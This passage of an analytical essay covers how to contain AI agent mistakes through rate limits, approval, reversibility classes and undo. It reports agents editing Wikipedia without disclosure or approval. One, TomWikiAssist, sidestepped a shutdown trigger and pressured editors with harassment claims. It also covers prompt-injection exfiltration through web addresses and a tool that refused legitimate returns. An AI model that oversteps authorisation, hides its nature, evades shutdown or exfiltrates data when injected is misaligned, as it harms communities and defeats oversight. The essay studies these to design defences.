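The employee had permission to run the command and was following an established procedure, so access controls would not have stopped the mistake. An agent with the same permission could make it much faster. Amazon Web Services concluded that the tool had allowed "too much capacity to be removed too quickly". It changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity.

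Slowing removals helps only if somebody notices in time, but a floor on the number of servers limits the loss even if nobody notices. If a system has n servers and must keep at least m, the most it can lose is the smaller of b + r·d and n − m. Suppose it has 100 servers and a floor of 80, and the tool removes one a minute. If somebody notices after five minutes, the system has lost about five servers. If nobody notices, the removals stop at 20.

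Amazon's floor applies to each subsystem separately. The mistaken command removed servers from subsystems that the employee hadn't meant to touch, and a floor for S3 as a whole might have allowed that. A company could set a floor for each database table, such as 95% of the rows it held the night before. This wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the most valuable 5%, so a floor works best where the items are interchangeable, as servers often are.

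### One limit for all of an operator's agents

If each agent has its own bucket, an operator with k agents can make k·(b + r·d) edits during the detection delay. Four agents that each make twenty edits a minute can make 80 a minute, which a few reviewers might sample. Business Today mentions another incident, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used a similar message board. At the same rate, that many agents could make 24,000 edits a minute. Starting another copy of an agent takes little effort, so a per-agent limit restrains an operator very little.

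If all of an operator's agents share one bucket, the bound stays at b + r·d however many agents there are. But one busy agent can then leave no tokens for the others. The operator can prevent this by also giving each agent a smaller limit. For example, if the shared limit is twenty edits a minute and each of four agents can make at most ten, a runaway agent leaves at least ten for the other three.

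To enforce a shared limit, a website has to know which agents belong together. GitHub can use the access token, since an app's limit depends on the type of token and on who owns or has installed the app. Wikipedia requires a bot's user page to identify the operator's main account. DseWiki had no such requirement. According to Nolan, about half the agents' accounts had names referring to OpenAI. A moderator could have grouped those but would have missed the rest. A site that can't tell which agents belong together can cap total edits by all new accounts, but this also slows down genuine newcomers. Enforcing a shared limit is easier for the operator, which knows which agents it is running and can make them all draw on the same bucket before their edits leave its system.

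### TomWikiAssist

An agent can also edit slowly enough to stay under every rate limit. Wikipedia's editors discussed this problem in March 2026 after discovering an agent called TomWikiAssist.

According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the TomWikiAssist account began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March and created several articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude with OpenClaw, software that lets a model act autonomously. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of a financial company. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could probably do a decent job of adding it. According to *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), a blog post published under the agent's name, Jacobs set a general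 direction, the agent chose the articles, and nobody reviewed the edits before they went live.

Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The agent disclosed on its user page that it was an AI only after this. One editor posted a string of characters meant to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent stopped replying. Another editor blocked the account. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that the account was blocked for creating articles without approval, a reason unrelated to editing speed.

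Several days later, the editor who had blocked the account asked what it had been for. Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page, and the agent answered there at length, naming its supposed operator. An editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. The agent then accused that editor of incivility and harassment and asked others to file a formal complaint on its behalf. Administrators responded by removing its access to the talk page. The editor it had accused later found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts to stop it.

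In its own post, TomWikiAssist describes its editing as "at scale" and calls the block fair. But The Wikipedian says the agent's pace and volume matched a human editor's, and argues that Wikipedia had no rule designed to catch this. It also notes that the agent did little damage. The case therefore does little to show that slow agents cause serious harm, but it is good evidence that an agent can publish several articles without editing fast enough to attract attention.

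Limits over longer periods would catch some slow agents. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) quotes Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed Wikipedia's later rule against AI-generated text, as saying that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". An agent that makes one edit every five minutes around the clock makes 288 a day. A limit of 50 a day would stop it after about four hours.

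No reasonable limit would catch an agent that makes five edits a day. Fortune (2026) describes a chemistry wiki on which agents made only about 30 edits between May and July while leaving links to help each other with tasks. The b + r·d bound still applies to such agents, but d can become very long because their pace doesn't draw attention. At five edits a day, an agent that goes unnoticed for a year makes 1,825 edits.

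### Disclosure and approval

The best reply is that disclosure and approval have to handle the problems that speed limits can't. Wikipedia requires approval for each task that a bot performs. The operator has to describe the task precisely, show that other editors agree with it, and identify the bot's account as automated. The bot usually also goes through a short trial in which people monitor its edits. If Jacobs had applied, editors could have discussed, before any of these articles appeared, whether they wanted an agent to write them.

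They would probably have refused. The bot policy already discourages unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as spelling corrections, where a bot can't reliably allow for every exception. Choosing a subject and writing an article about it requires far more judgement. On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia went further and prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, except for translation and for suggesting improvements to an editor's own writing.

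An approval rule also makes enforcement easier, because any administrator can block an unapproved bot without first checking every article for errors. Once an operator has registered, administrators know who must repair any damage and which agents should share a limit. Reviewers also know which edits to sample, so registration can shorten the detection delay.

All this depends on the operator coming forward, and editors had to recognise TomWikiAssist's writing before they could flag it. On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had edited a range of articles, ignored warnings and hidden behind home internet connections. They blocked it as well. OpenAI's agents also tried to edit Wikipedia without disclosure or approval, according to Greig, although their edits were never published.

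Wikimedia has since asked AI companies to make their systems easy for websites to identify. A company could do this by having its agents sign every request with the company's name. Volunteer moderators would then no longer have to guess from writing style or pace whether an account is run by an AI agent.

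## Asking first when a change cannot be undone

Wikipedia approves a bot's task as a whole. An operator can also require approval for single actions. Approving every action is impractical with a fast agent, but if no action needs approval, nobody can stop an announcement or a payment. The operator can avoid both problems by letting the agent go ahead with anything the operator can undo and having a person decide about the rest. *Parallax* (2026), a design for agent systems, saves enough state to roll back changes within the system's own control and recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside it. *MemTX* (2026) also checks only irreversible calls. For instance, it holds back a refund until the agent has settled whether the customer is eligible.

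The case for this rule comes from the cost of a mistake. Suppose an action has a probability p of being wrong, a mistake leaves a loss L even after the best available undo, and a review takes c minutes of somebody's time. If reviewers catch a share q of the mistakes they see, asking is worthwhile when

q·p·L > c

Suppose one action in a hundred is wrong, a review takes a minute and reviewers catch every mistake. If a misplaced plank takes five minutes to put back, asking before each plank change saves only three seconds of repair on average. When the mistake would destroy a build that took 200 hours, the same one-minute review saves an average of two hours of work. Better models make both mistakes less likely, but losing the build would still be far worse than having to put back a plank.

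It is also easier to tell beforehand whether an action can be undone than whether it is wise, because reversibility depends on facts about the software, such as whether a saved copy exists and whose account can restore it.

### Five classes of action

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, R0 to R4. The table applies them to the Minecraft server.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
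|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Looking up which blocks are in a wall | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the saved prior state | Replacing a plank whose prior value is in the journal | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Burning logs that coal can make up for | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Giving a stranger access to the neighbour's chest | Ask each time |
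| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Announcing in chat that the oak house is abandoned | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if the system has saved the prior state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore that state without a person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Under the second condition, the same loss can belong to different classes for different accounts. CoreProtect can restore wooden logs that an agent has burned, but only an administrator can run the command, so an agent that joined as an ordinary player can't rely on getting them back.

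The third condition is hard to apply in a shared environment because other people see almost everything. If a passer-by's glance at the stone in the wall counted, hardly any edit on a busy server would be R1. Waghmare and Sufi avoid this by separating intended disclosure, which is always R4, from incidental notice, which doesn't change the class. They admit that the boundary needs clearer guidance. R2 has a similar gap. It allows a substitute if the "principal" accepts it, meaning the party whose authority the agent uses. On a shared server, the principal could be the player who ordered the market hall, even though the neighbour lost the logs.

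The classifier checks each call's details as well as the tool's name. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads, but it can call a function that changes data, so the first word isn't enough to put it in R0. An action's worst effect determines its class, and any call the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4.

An operator can lower some actions to R1 by saving the prior state first, but a saved copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure. The software must confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts. If saving fails, the action returns to its original class, and a person may have to decide whether to allow it. This is a safer default than Hermes Agent's, which lets the agent proceed after a failed snapshot.

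### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the software through which an agent calls them.

| Class | Number of tools | Share of the tools that change something |
|---|---|---|
| No effect (R0) | 333 | – |
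| Restorable (R1) | 31 | 15% |
| Compensable (R2) | 18 | 9% |
| Hard to recover (R3) | 39 | 19% |
| Irreversible (R4) | 115 | 57% |

Most of the tools change nothing. Of the 203 that make changes, more than half are R4 and few are R1, which limits how much undo can help. But these are counts of tools, not calls, and a building agent might place a thousand blocks for every message it sends.

The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI help. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Only 75 of those ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. An AI had proposed 139 of the 148 ratings, and Sufi approved them in batches, so the review was not independent and can't settle which labels are right.

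The disagreement was greatest for R1, the class that matters most for undo. Of the 31 tools labelled R1, the review kept one there and moved the other 30 to R2, R3 or R4. In their own tests on files, databases and browsers, Waghmare and Sufi found conditions under which a documented undo fails. An operator should therefore test each tool's undo before letting an agent use the tool unsupervised.

### Hints from tool makers

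MCP already lets tool makers describe their tools with four hints. According to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), these indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with anything outside its own system. A client might skip confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. If a maker leaves the hints out, the client should assume that the tool can make destructive changes, is unsafe to call repeatedly, and deals with things outside its own system.

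Hints can be false, and during their design Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The designers compromised by calling the flags hints, and Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* tells clients never to base decisions about tools on hints from untrusted servers. In practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

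Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes and could compare 481 tools. The translated hints differed from their own classifications for 118 tools, or about a quarter. Some differences were unavoidable because the hints can't express compensation, so all 13 R2 tools in the comparison were classified differently.

Many of the differences would have no effect, because both classes lead to the same decision. If a client asks for approval from R2 upwards, using the hints instead of the registry changes the outcome for 61 tools, adding a prompt for 41 and removing one for 20. Ten of those 20 have a read-only hint, although the registry puts them in R4. Either source could be wrong about a particular tool, but a false read-only hint is the more dangerous error because it removes the approval prompt.

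### Replaying recorded runs

A tool's risk also depends on what else the agent can do. Searching a mailbox is fairly harmless unless the agent can also send what it finds to a stranger. Waghmare and Sufi handle this with a session guard. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send information out as R4, unless the operator has approved the destination.

The guard was tested on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in text that agents read, and τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The test replayed the recorded calls, without running the agent again, and counted those at which the guard would have asked for approval.

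The attack succeeded in 47 of the 949 runs that contained an attacker's planted instructions, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of those 47 to a particular action. The table compares the guard with simpler rules.

| Rule | Attack actions caught (of 29) | Approval requests in 1,209 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
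| Session guard, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard caught 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule and needed only nine more approvals, but all 11 depend on how the guard treats web visits. Opening a page can send information, because the address itself can carry it. If an agent follows a planted instruction to open an attacker's site and add a private message to the end of the address, the site's owner receives the message. The read/write rule allows this because it counts the visit as reading, while the session guard counts it as sending. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reads, the guard caught 18 attack actions, the same number as the read/write rule. The result is good evidence for watching web requests, but it doesn't show that the five classes catch more attacks.

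The classes also did not reduce interruptions. In the three customer service settings, the guard and the read/write rule produced the same number of requests, because the agent's writes were mostly bookings, refunds and the like, and none could be restored easily enough for the agent to proceed without asking. Saving prior states in advance removed one request out of 1,904. The reduction would probably be much larger for an agent that builds on a server with a journal, because most of its work is reversible and nearly all of a market hall's 2,000 blocks could be R1.

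### Searching for a way back

Waghmare and Sufi's method looks up a class that somebody has assigned. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the steps that would reverse a call before allowing it.

A person first writes down, for each tool, which other tool reverses it, under what conditions, and what the reversal loses. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR searches this list, checks the conditions against the current state and assembles a sequence of reversing steps. Each step gets a score:

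- for an exact inverse, w, the weight that the person gave the entry to reflect their confidence in it;
- for a compensating action, w·(1 − loss), where the loss is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1;
- for an irreversible step or an external effect, 0.

POLAR gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step and refuses the call if the score is below 0.80. Suppose cancelling a booking has a weight of 0.95. If the cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.855 and the agent may book. If the fee counts as a loss of 0.2, the score drops to 0.76 and POLAR refuses the booking.

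Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six models and three kinds of customer service. The average task-completion score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. In the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the scores of the two stronger ones fell. In the retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often refused returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately have wanted.

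In a further test, Kang and colleagues removed everything except exact inverses from the airline list. The list had none, so POLAR refused almost every change. The score with Qwen3-8B still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. The gain may come from stopping a weak model from changing things rather than from the search.

POLAR's results support asking the user before an irreversible change more than they support refusing to make it. A customer who returns a jacket wants the return to happen, even if the shop can't reverse it. POLAR can ask for confirmation instead of refusing, but Kang and colleagues withheld the results for the version that asks because their records conflicted.

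### When the user changes their mind

An action can also become a mistake after the agent has taken it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study users who change their instructions while an agent is working. They define an inverse action with a formula. An action a is reversible if some action a⁻¹ satisfies

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) = id

where the left side means doing a and then a⁻¹, and id means no change. Their compensable and irreversible actions correspond roughly to R2 and R4.

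Their harmless class, "idempotent", has two definitions that don't agree. The text says these actions don't change the world, but the formula requires only that doing one twice has the same effect as doing it once. Replacing a plank in the neighbour's wall with stone satisfies the formula, since placing the stone again changes nothing, but the plank is still gone. An operator who used the formula to decide which actions need no undo would wrongly include this one.

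The paper's main claim is that the reversibility of an agent's actions limits how well it can adapt. If a new instruction conflicts with a compensable action, compensating for that action takes resources, however good the model is. If it conflicts with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instruction.

To avoid unnecessary losses when an instruction changes, Zhai and colleagues have the agent find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction and return to just before it. Suppose an agent has researched venues, drafted a budget and sent a proposal for an indoor dinner, and the user now wants an outdoor barbecue. The agent keeps the research and the budget, sends a correction and replans the rest.

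One test compared seven methods over a total of 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools. This rule scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and wasted an average of 0.78 completed steps, while starting over scored 3.17 and wasted 11.41. The rule wasted so few steps partly because the user in the test always changed the instruction immediately after the first conflicting action, which left little to discard. The benefit to quality depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, about the same as an agent that ignored the new instruction (2.08).

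Researchers had already tried to make agents value keeping their options open. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) proposed relative reachability, which Waghmare and Sufi cite as a forerunner. It compares how easily the agent can reach each possible state now with how easily it could have done so from a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted from doing nothing. The agent's penalty is the average loss:

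penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(now, s))

Here R is 1 if the agent can reach the state immediately and 0 if it never can. Burning the last oak log in a small world would make every state that contains an oak log unreachable, so the penalty would be large. The method gives a graded score and doesn't require anyone to label each tool. But calculating the score requires a model of which states lead to which, and a Minecraft world or a company's systems have far too many states to list.

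### Delaying the irreversible step

Zhai and colleagues suggest arranging work so that irreversible steps come late. An operator can also split such a step in two, leaving a gap in which anyone can still cancel it. For example, the agent drafts an email, and a person or a timer sends it later. With soft deletion, the agent hides a record or moves it elsewhere, and the system erases it after a set time. STRATUS does something similar when it moves a file to a backup volume. On the Minecraft server, the agent could put the neighbour's logs in a holding chest for a week before burning them.

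The agent can often keep working during the delay, and the reviewer can look at several held actions together. *Cordon* (2026) holds all of a task's pending effects until a final check, which can reveal problems that separate approvals miss. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that an action may be harmless alone and still complete something the user has forbidden. For example, a user might approve copying the payroll to a shared folder and later approve making that folder public, without connecting the two.

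The operator also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. An email program with an "undo send" button treats silence as consent. In *Right to History* (2026), a design for agents' action records, a held action that reaches its time limit counts as rejected. Treating silence as consent is reasonable only if the affected person is likely to look in time, and a ten-minute delay doesn't help a neighbour who is asleep. Treating silence as rejection is safer, but tasks will stall whenever the reviewer is busy.

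Waiting for approval creates another risk, because the situation may change in the meantime. An agent might propose removing a chest because it is empty, and another player might fill it before anyone approves the removal. *Right to History* therefore repeats most of its checks after approval. But cancelling the action whenever anything has changed would be too strict. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent about to promote a data snapshot to wider use. The snapshot's version number goes up if somebody adds an audit note, which is harmless, and also if the snapshot fails validation, which makes it unsafe to promote. The software should therefore recheck the fact the decision depended on, such as whether the chest is still empty.

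Some steps can't wait for approval. An agent can't plan the rest of a trip around a flight that may sell out before it's booked, and a fire does more damage if the order to put it out is delayed. A person has to decide on these steps in advance, for instance by approving a budget for flights.

### People approve without reading

All of this assumes that people think about an action before approving it, and there is good evidence that they often don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its coding agent. This figure alone is weak evidence that they approve without thinking, because most of the commands were probably safe.

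A controlled study found more worrying results. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These rates are very low, even allowing for the study's limitations. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts.

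*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 users of AI agents. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files.

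Asking only about irreversible actions should help by reducing the number of prompts, since attention fell as prompts accumulated. But testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer prompts won't be enough if each one is still hard to understand. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products display a raw command on a single line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action, with extra confirmation if recovery would be difficult.

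People push back when they have something more meaningful to judge. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of these users probably preferred another approach, so this doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it suggests that they read the plans.

Anthropic's alternative leaves most of the decisions to a second model, which reviews each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In the study, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers rejected only six of those 116, so adding their judgement to the model's would still have left 110 misses. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the actions themselves.

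By the earlier formula, asking can be worthwhile even when reviewers are careless. If they catch 13.6% of mistakes, a one-minute question about the 200-hour build still saves 16 minutes on average. But when the agent is wrong, the build is still lost about 86% of the time, so an operator who can add a delay or a backup shouldn't rely on the question alone.

### Confirmation in Minecraft

In *MineNPC-Task*, Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a Minecraft agent that needs explicit confirmation before any destructive operation. When a player asks for something, the agent shows a short plan, usually three to five steps, and asks one question if it lacks a detail. Eight experienced players tried it with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The study didn't measure whether the confirmations prevented damage.

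It also doesn't define "destructive", which is hard to apply in Minecraft. One player asked for 20 blocks of cobblestone, which the agent can get only by breaking 20 blocks. If the agent asked about each one, the player would get used to clicking yes. A rule based on reversibility is more useful. The agent can dig up natural stone without asking if the server keeps a journal, but it should ask before it lights a fire or pours lava near a house.

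Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will carry it out correctly. Of the 216 steps the agent attempted, 71 failed, some because its code contained invalid positions or quantities. A player who approves "clear the site for the market hall" may have agreed to something different from what the program will do. The confirmation should therefore list the blocks the program will remove and point out any that belong to the oak house, and the server should stop the program if it tries to remove any block not listed.

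## What a journal does not record or cannot restore

If a player approves the wrong list of blocks and the agent takes down part of the oak house, the operator has to rely on undo. Defenders of undo argue that this usually works, because most of what agents change is ordinary data that software can save first and put back later. *Parallax* goes further and claims that no action within the system's own control is irreversible if the system saves the prior state. Critics reply that the serious consequences are mostly outside the system's control.

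The defenders' best figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls sampled at random from its customers' traffic, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nobody tested whether the other 99.2% could be reversed. The sample also gives extra weight to coding jobs, which involve many small file edits.

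Even if the figure is right, a small share of actions can cause most of the harm. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes. Undo completely reverses 992 of them, each of which would have wasted five minutes of somebody's time, or 83 hours in total. The other eight waste 20 hours each, or 160 hours in total. Undo has reversed 99.2% of the mistakes but removed only about a third of the harm.

Both sides agree that outside effects are the hardest to undo. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a product from the software company Rubrik that rolls back agents' changes to files, databases and code. Rubrik's head of AI warned that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's walls are harder to undo. The two sides disagree about how much of the total harm these actions cause and how completely undo works on everything else.

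### Indirect changes in Minecraft

A journal can miss changes even inside the system that keeps it. WorldEdit, a Minecraft add-on for changing many blocks at once, keeps a history of edits that players can undo. According to WorldEdit's *History*, the history covers only direct changes, so it leaves out liquids that start to flow and attached blocks, such as doors and signs, that fall off.

Suppose the agent uses WorldEdit to clear a wall of the oak house, and the neighbour's sign falls off. The undo restores the planks but not the sign. If the wall was holding back a pond, the undo closes the gap but doesn't replace the torches the water washed away.

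The history is also short. WorldEdit keeps the last 15 actions by default. An agent that gave one command every 35 seconds, the pace of the Gemini team's programs, would push a mistake out of the history in under nine minutes. Another player with permission can undo the agent's edits while the agent is logged in and for up to ten minutes after it leaves. A neighbour who finds the damage hours later would need a separate log or a backup.

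An operator can lengthen the history in WorldEdit's settings, but that doesn't help with the sign. A checkpoint of the area around the edit would include the sign, the torches and anything else the agent disturbed indirectly. The checkpoint would have to cover everywhere the water might flow.

### Stolen goods

A rollback can also put back too much. Prism, another logging add-on, gives the example of a player who breaks a diamond block and keeps it. A rollback places a diamond block where the old one stood, but Prism has no reliable way to take the original from the player, so there are now two. Prism leaves the server's staff to check what the player is carrying and decide on a punishment.

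If the thief is an agent, the operator can empty its inventory. This doesn't work if the agent has already given the block to the player who ordered the market hall, or traded it for glass. Diamond blocks are interchangeable, so nobody can tell by looking which one was stolen. Players could exploit the rollback by arranging a theft, asking staff to reverse it and sharing the extra block.

Companies face a similar problem when a database describes physical goods. Suppose an agent ships a lamp to the wrong customer and the operator rolls the stock table back to before the order. The table now matches its earlier state exactly, but it wrongly lists the lamp as on the shelf when it is in a van. The shop instead needs a compensating action, which here means recording the shipment as a mistake, asking for the lamp back and sending another to the right customer.

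### Tests on Git, SQLite and browser drafts

*Can You Undo It?* (November 2026) contains the most careful tests of these gaps. Waghmare and Sufi ran real tools on small made-up projects and databases, applied an undo and compared the result with the original state. They tested 16 situations with git and SQLite, using two sample texts in each, and a complete repeat gave the same results.

In git, a "soft reset" undoes a commit (a saved version) by moving the branch back to the previous commit without changing the files. After an ordinary commit, this left the branch, the files and the index, which holds the changes selected for the next commit, as they had been before the commit.

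The exception was a commit that completed a merge, which combines two lines of work. While a merge is pending, git keeps markers that identify the incoming work. The soft reset restored the branch, index and files but not these markers. The project would look right, but the next commit would be an ordinary one, with no record that the two lines of work had been joined.

In SQLite, creating a table and then deleting it usually restored the database. But if the table used a numbering feature called AUTOINCREMENT, SQLite also created an internal table to keep count, which remained, empty, after the deletion. This would rarely matter to a user. A more serious problem was that SQLite's ROLLBACK command couldn't reverse an agent's update, because the tool had already made the change permanent by the time it returned a result. Writing back a saved copy of the earlier value did reverse the update.

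The browser tests involved text that somebody had typed into a web page but not submitted. An agent tidying a person's tabs could easily close such a page. The table shows what the browser's own restore feature recovered when it reopened the closed tab.

| How the page handled the draft | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Full text | Full text | Nothing |
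| Saved for the current session only | Full text | Full text | Nothing |
| Saved on the computer after every change | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| Saved on the computer after the first edit only | Full text | Full text | First edit only |
| Formatted-text editor, nothing saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Opening the same address in a new tab was less effective. In all three browsers, it brought back only what the page had saved on the computer. The differences between browsers may be partly due to the method, since Safari ran as a normal desktop program and the other two ran without a visible window. Still, the same command to close a tab can have several outcomes, and an agent can't tell from the command which one to expect.

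### What "exact" means

An undo is exact only with respect to the things somebody checks. Let m(s) be the part of a state s that a test measures. The undo passes if

m(state after the action and its undo) = m(state before the action)

For git, Waghmare and Sufi measured the branch, the index, the files and the merge markers. If they had left out the markers, the soft reset would have passed in the merge case too. For SQLite, they compared the tables' structure and rows but not the layout of the database file on disk.

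Every test needs a limit like this, because almost no undo restores every byte on a computer; the journal, for instance, has grown. The right limit depends on what could cause harm. The git tests left out commits that no branch uses any more, which is reasonable if someone only wants the project back. But suppose an agent commits a file containing a password, and its owner undoes the commit and deletes the password from the file. Git normally keeps the abandoned commit for weeks, so anyone who copies the whole folder can still recover the password.

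The same question applies to the formula from Zhai and colleagues, in which an action followed by its inverse equals "no change". An operator relying on a promise of exact restoration should ask which parts of the state the promise covers, and whether they include everything other users depend on.

### When the confirmation is lost

An action can leave a request in the agent's log but no result, as with the payment to Bob that a crash interrupted. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how agents cope with this. They ran each of 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer, once normally and once with the confirmation removed after the simulated service had carried out the request. Two small Llama models from 2024 succeeded in 84% of the normal runs. On tasks they could do normally, they succeeded only 47% of the time when the confirmation was removed.

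Agents that simply retried produced duplicates in 53.3% of trials. A local journal barely helped, with duplicates in 51.7%, because it gave the agent no way to check what had happened at the service. Attaching a reference number to each request prevented every duplicate in the three tasks where the service recognised repeated numbers. Rates would differ for stronger models, but an incomplete log would still not show whether the money had moved, so the agent has to check with the bank before retrying the transfer or trying to undo it.

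### Messages that people have read

In *The Transaction Concept*, the database researcher Jim Gray (1981) described a class of actions that no log can reverse. He called them "real" actions and gave cash dispensers and aeroplane wings as examples. Errors in completed transactions call for compensation, as when an employer pays an underpaid worker the difference. *Cordon* makes the same distinction for agents. It guarantees rollback only for local state, and for effects that have left the system it provides only a record of what happened or a compensating action.

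Attempts to recall a sent email can fail, and Microsoft has measured how often. In 2019, users of its email service tried to recall a message about 800,000 times a day and succeeded 40% of the time, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023). That left about 480,000 failures a day. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) reports a success rate of over 90% for a redesigned version, based on several months of use by Microsoft employees.

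But "success" here means that the software deleted the recipient's copy. Microsoft attributes the higher rate partly to the new version's ability to delete messages that the recipient has already read, which the old version couldn't do. In some of the added successes, therefore, the recipient already knows what the message said. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* adds that recall doesn't reach other organisations or copies that a recipient has forwarded by hand.

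Deleting a message can also confuse people who have already read it. Neowin's *Microsoft announces new updates for Message Recall feature in Exchange Online* reports that Microsoft added optional notices for this reason.

In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) designed an email server to deal with this problem. An administrator could return the whole server to an earlier time, repair it and replay what users had done since then. If the repair changed or removed a message that somebody had already seen, the server put a note in that person's mailbox explaining and apologising for the change. Brown and Patterson expected users to accept such changes if they were explained, noting that people already tolerated virus filters that replace messages with a notice.

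They also delayed some messages so that fewer would need an apology. When mail couldn't be delivered, the server immediately notified the sender that it would keep trying, and typically waited four hours before reporting a final failure. An administrator could use that time to fix a wrong setting so the mail was delivered normally. After the final report, the server would not deliver the message even if it could, because the sender might already have acted on the report.

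If an agent falsely announces that the oak house is abandoned, the best compensation is a correction that reaches everyone who saw the announcement before they act on it. The agent needs a list of recipients and a way to find every message that repeated the error. Ding and colleagues recommend linking each outside effect to the stored records that justified it, so that if a record turns out to be wrong, the operator can look up which messages relied on it. Even a prompt correction doesn't help if a player has already taken the neighbour's door.

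### Disclosed secrets

Compensation can work well for a leaked password, because the password is useful only while it still works. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* advises owners to cancel or replace a leaked password first, and says this may be all they need to do.

Erasing the password from the project's history is much harder. The owner can't remove it from copies that other people have downloaded, and a colleague who uploads work from an old copy can bring it back. The erasure can even help a snooper who has an old copy, because they can see where the history has changed and look there for what the owner wanted to hide.

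Owners often don't replace leaked passwords and access keys. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested those that had been valid when it found them in public. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that more than 64% of those from 2022 still worked in January 2026, as did 77% of those from 2025. GitGuardian attributes the delay to fear that replacing a key will break a running service. The company benefits from alarming figures, but these fit the general problem that a compensating action may exist and never be taken. An operator can limit how long a leaked key works by giving agents only keys that expire within hours.

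Replacing a password doesn't reverse what an intruder did before the change. Nobody can replace a medical history or a home address that a stalker has read. For secrets like these, compensation is limited to warning the person, helping them protect themselves and paying for the damage.

### Lost time and broken objects

An undo can restore a person's work but not the hours they spent without it. Zhai and colleagues call running time a sunk cost and leave it out of their model because it doesn't affect the decision to roll back. That is sensible for deciding what the agent should do next, but not for measuring how much harm an undo removes. Amazon fully restored S3 after its 2017 outage, but customers had still lost more than four hours of service.

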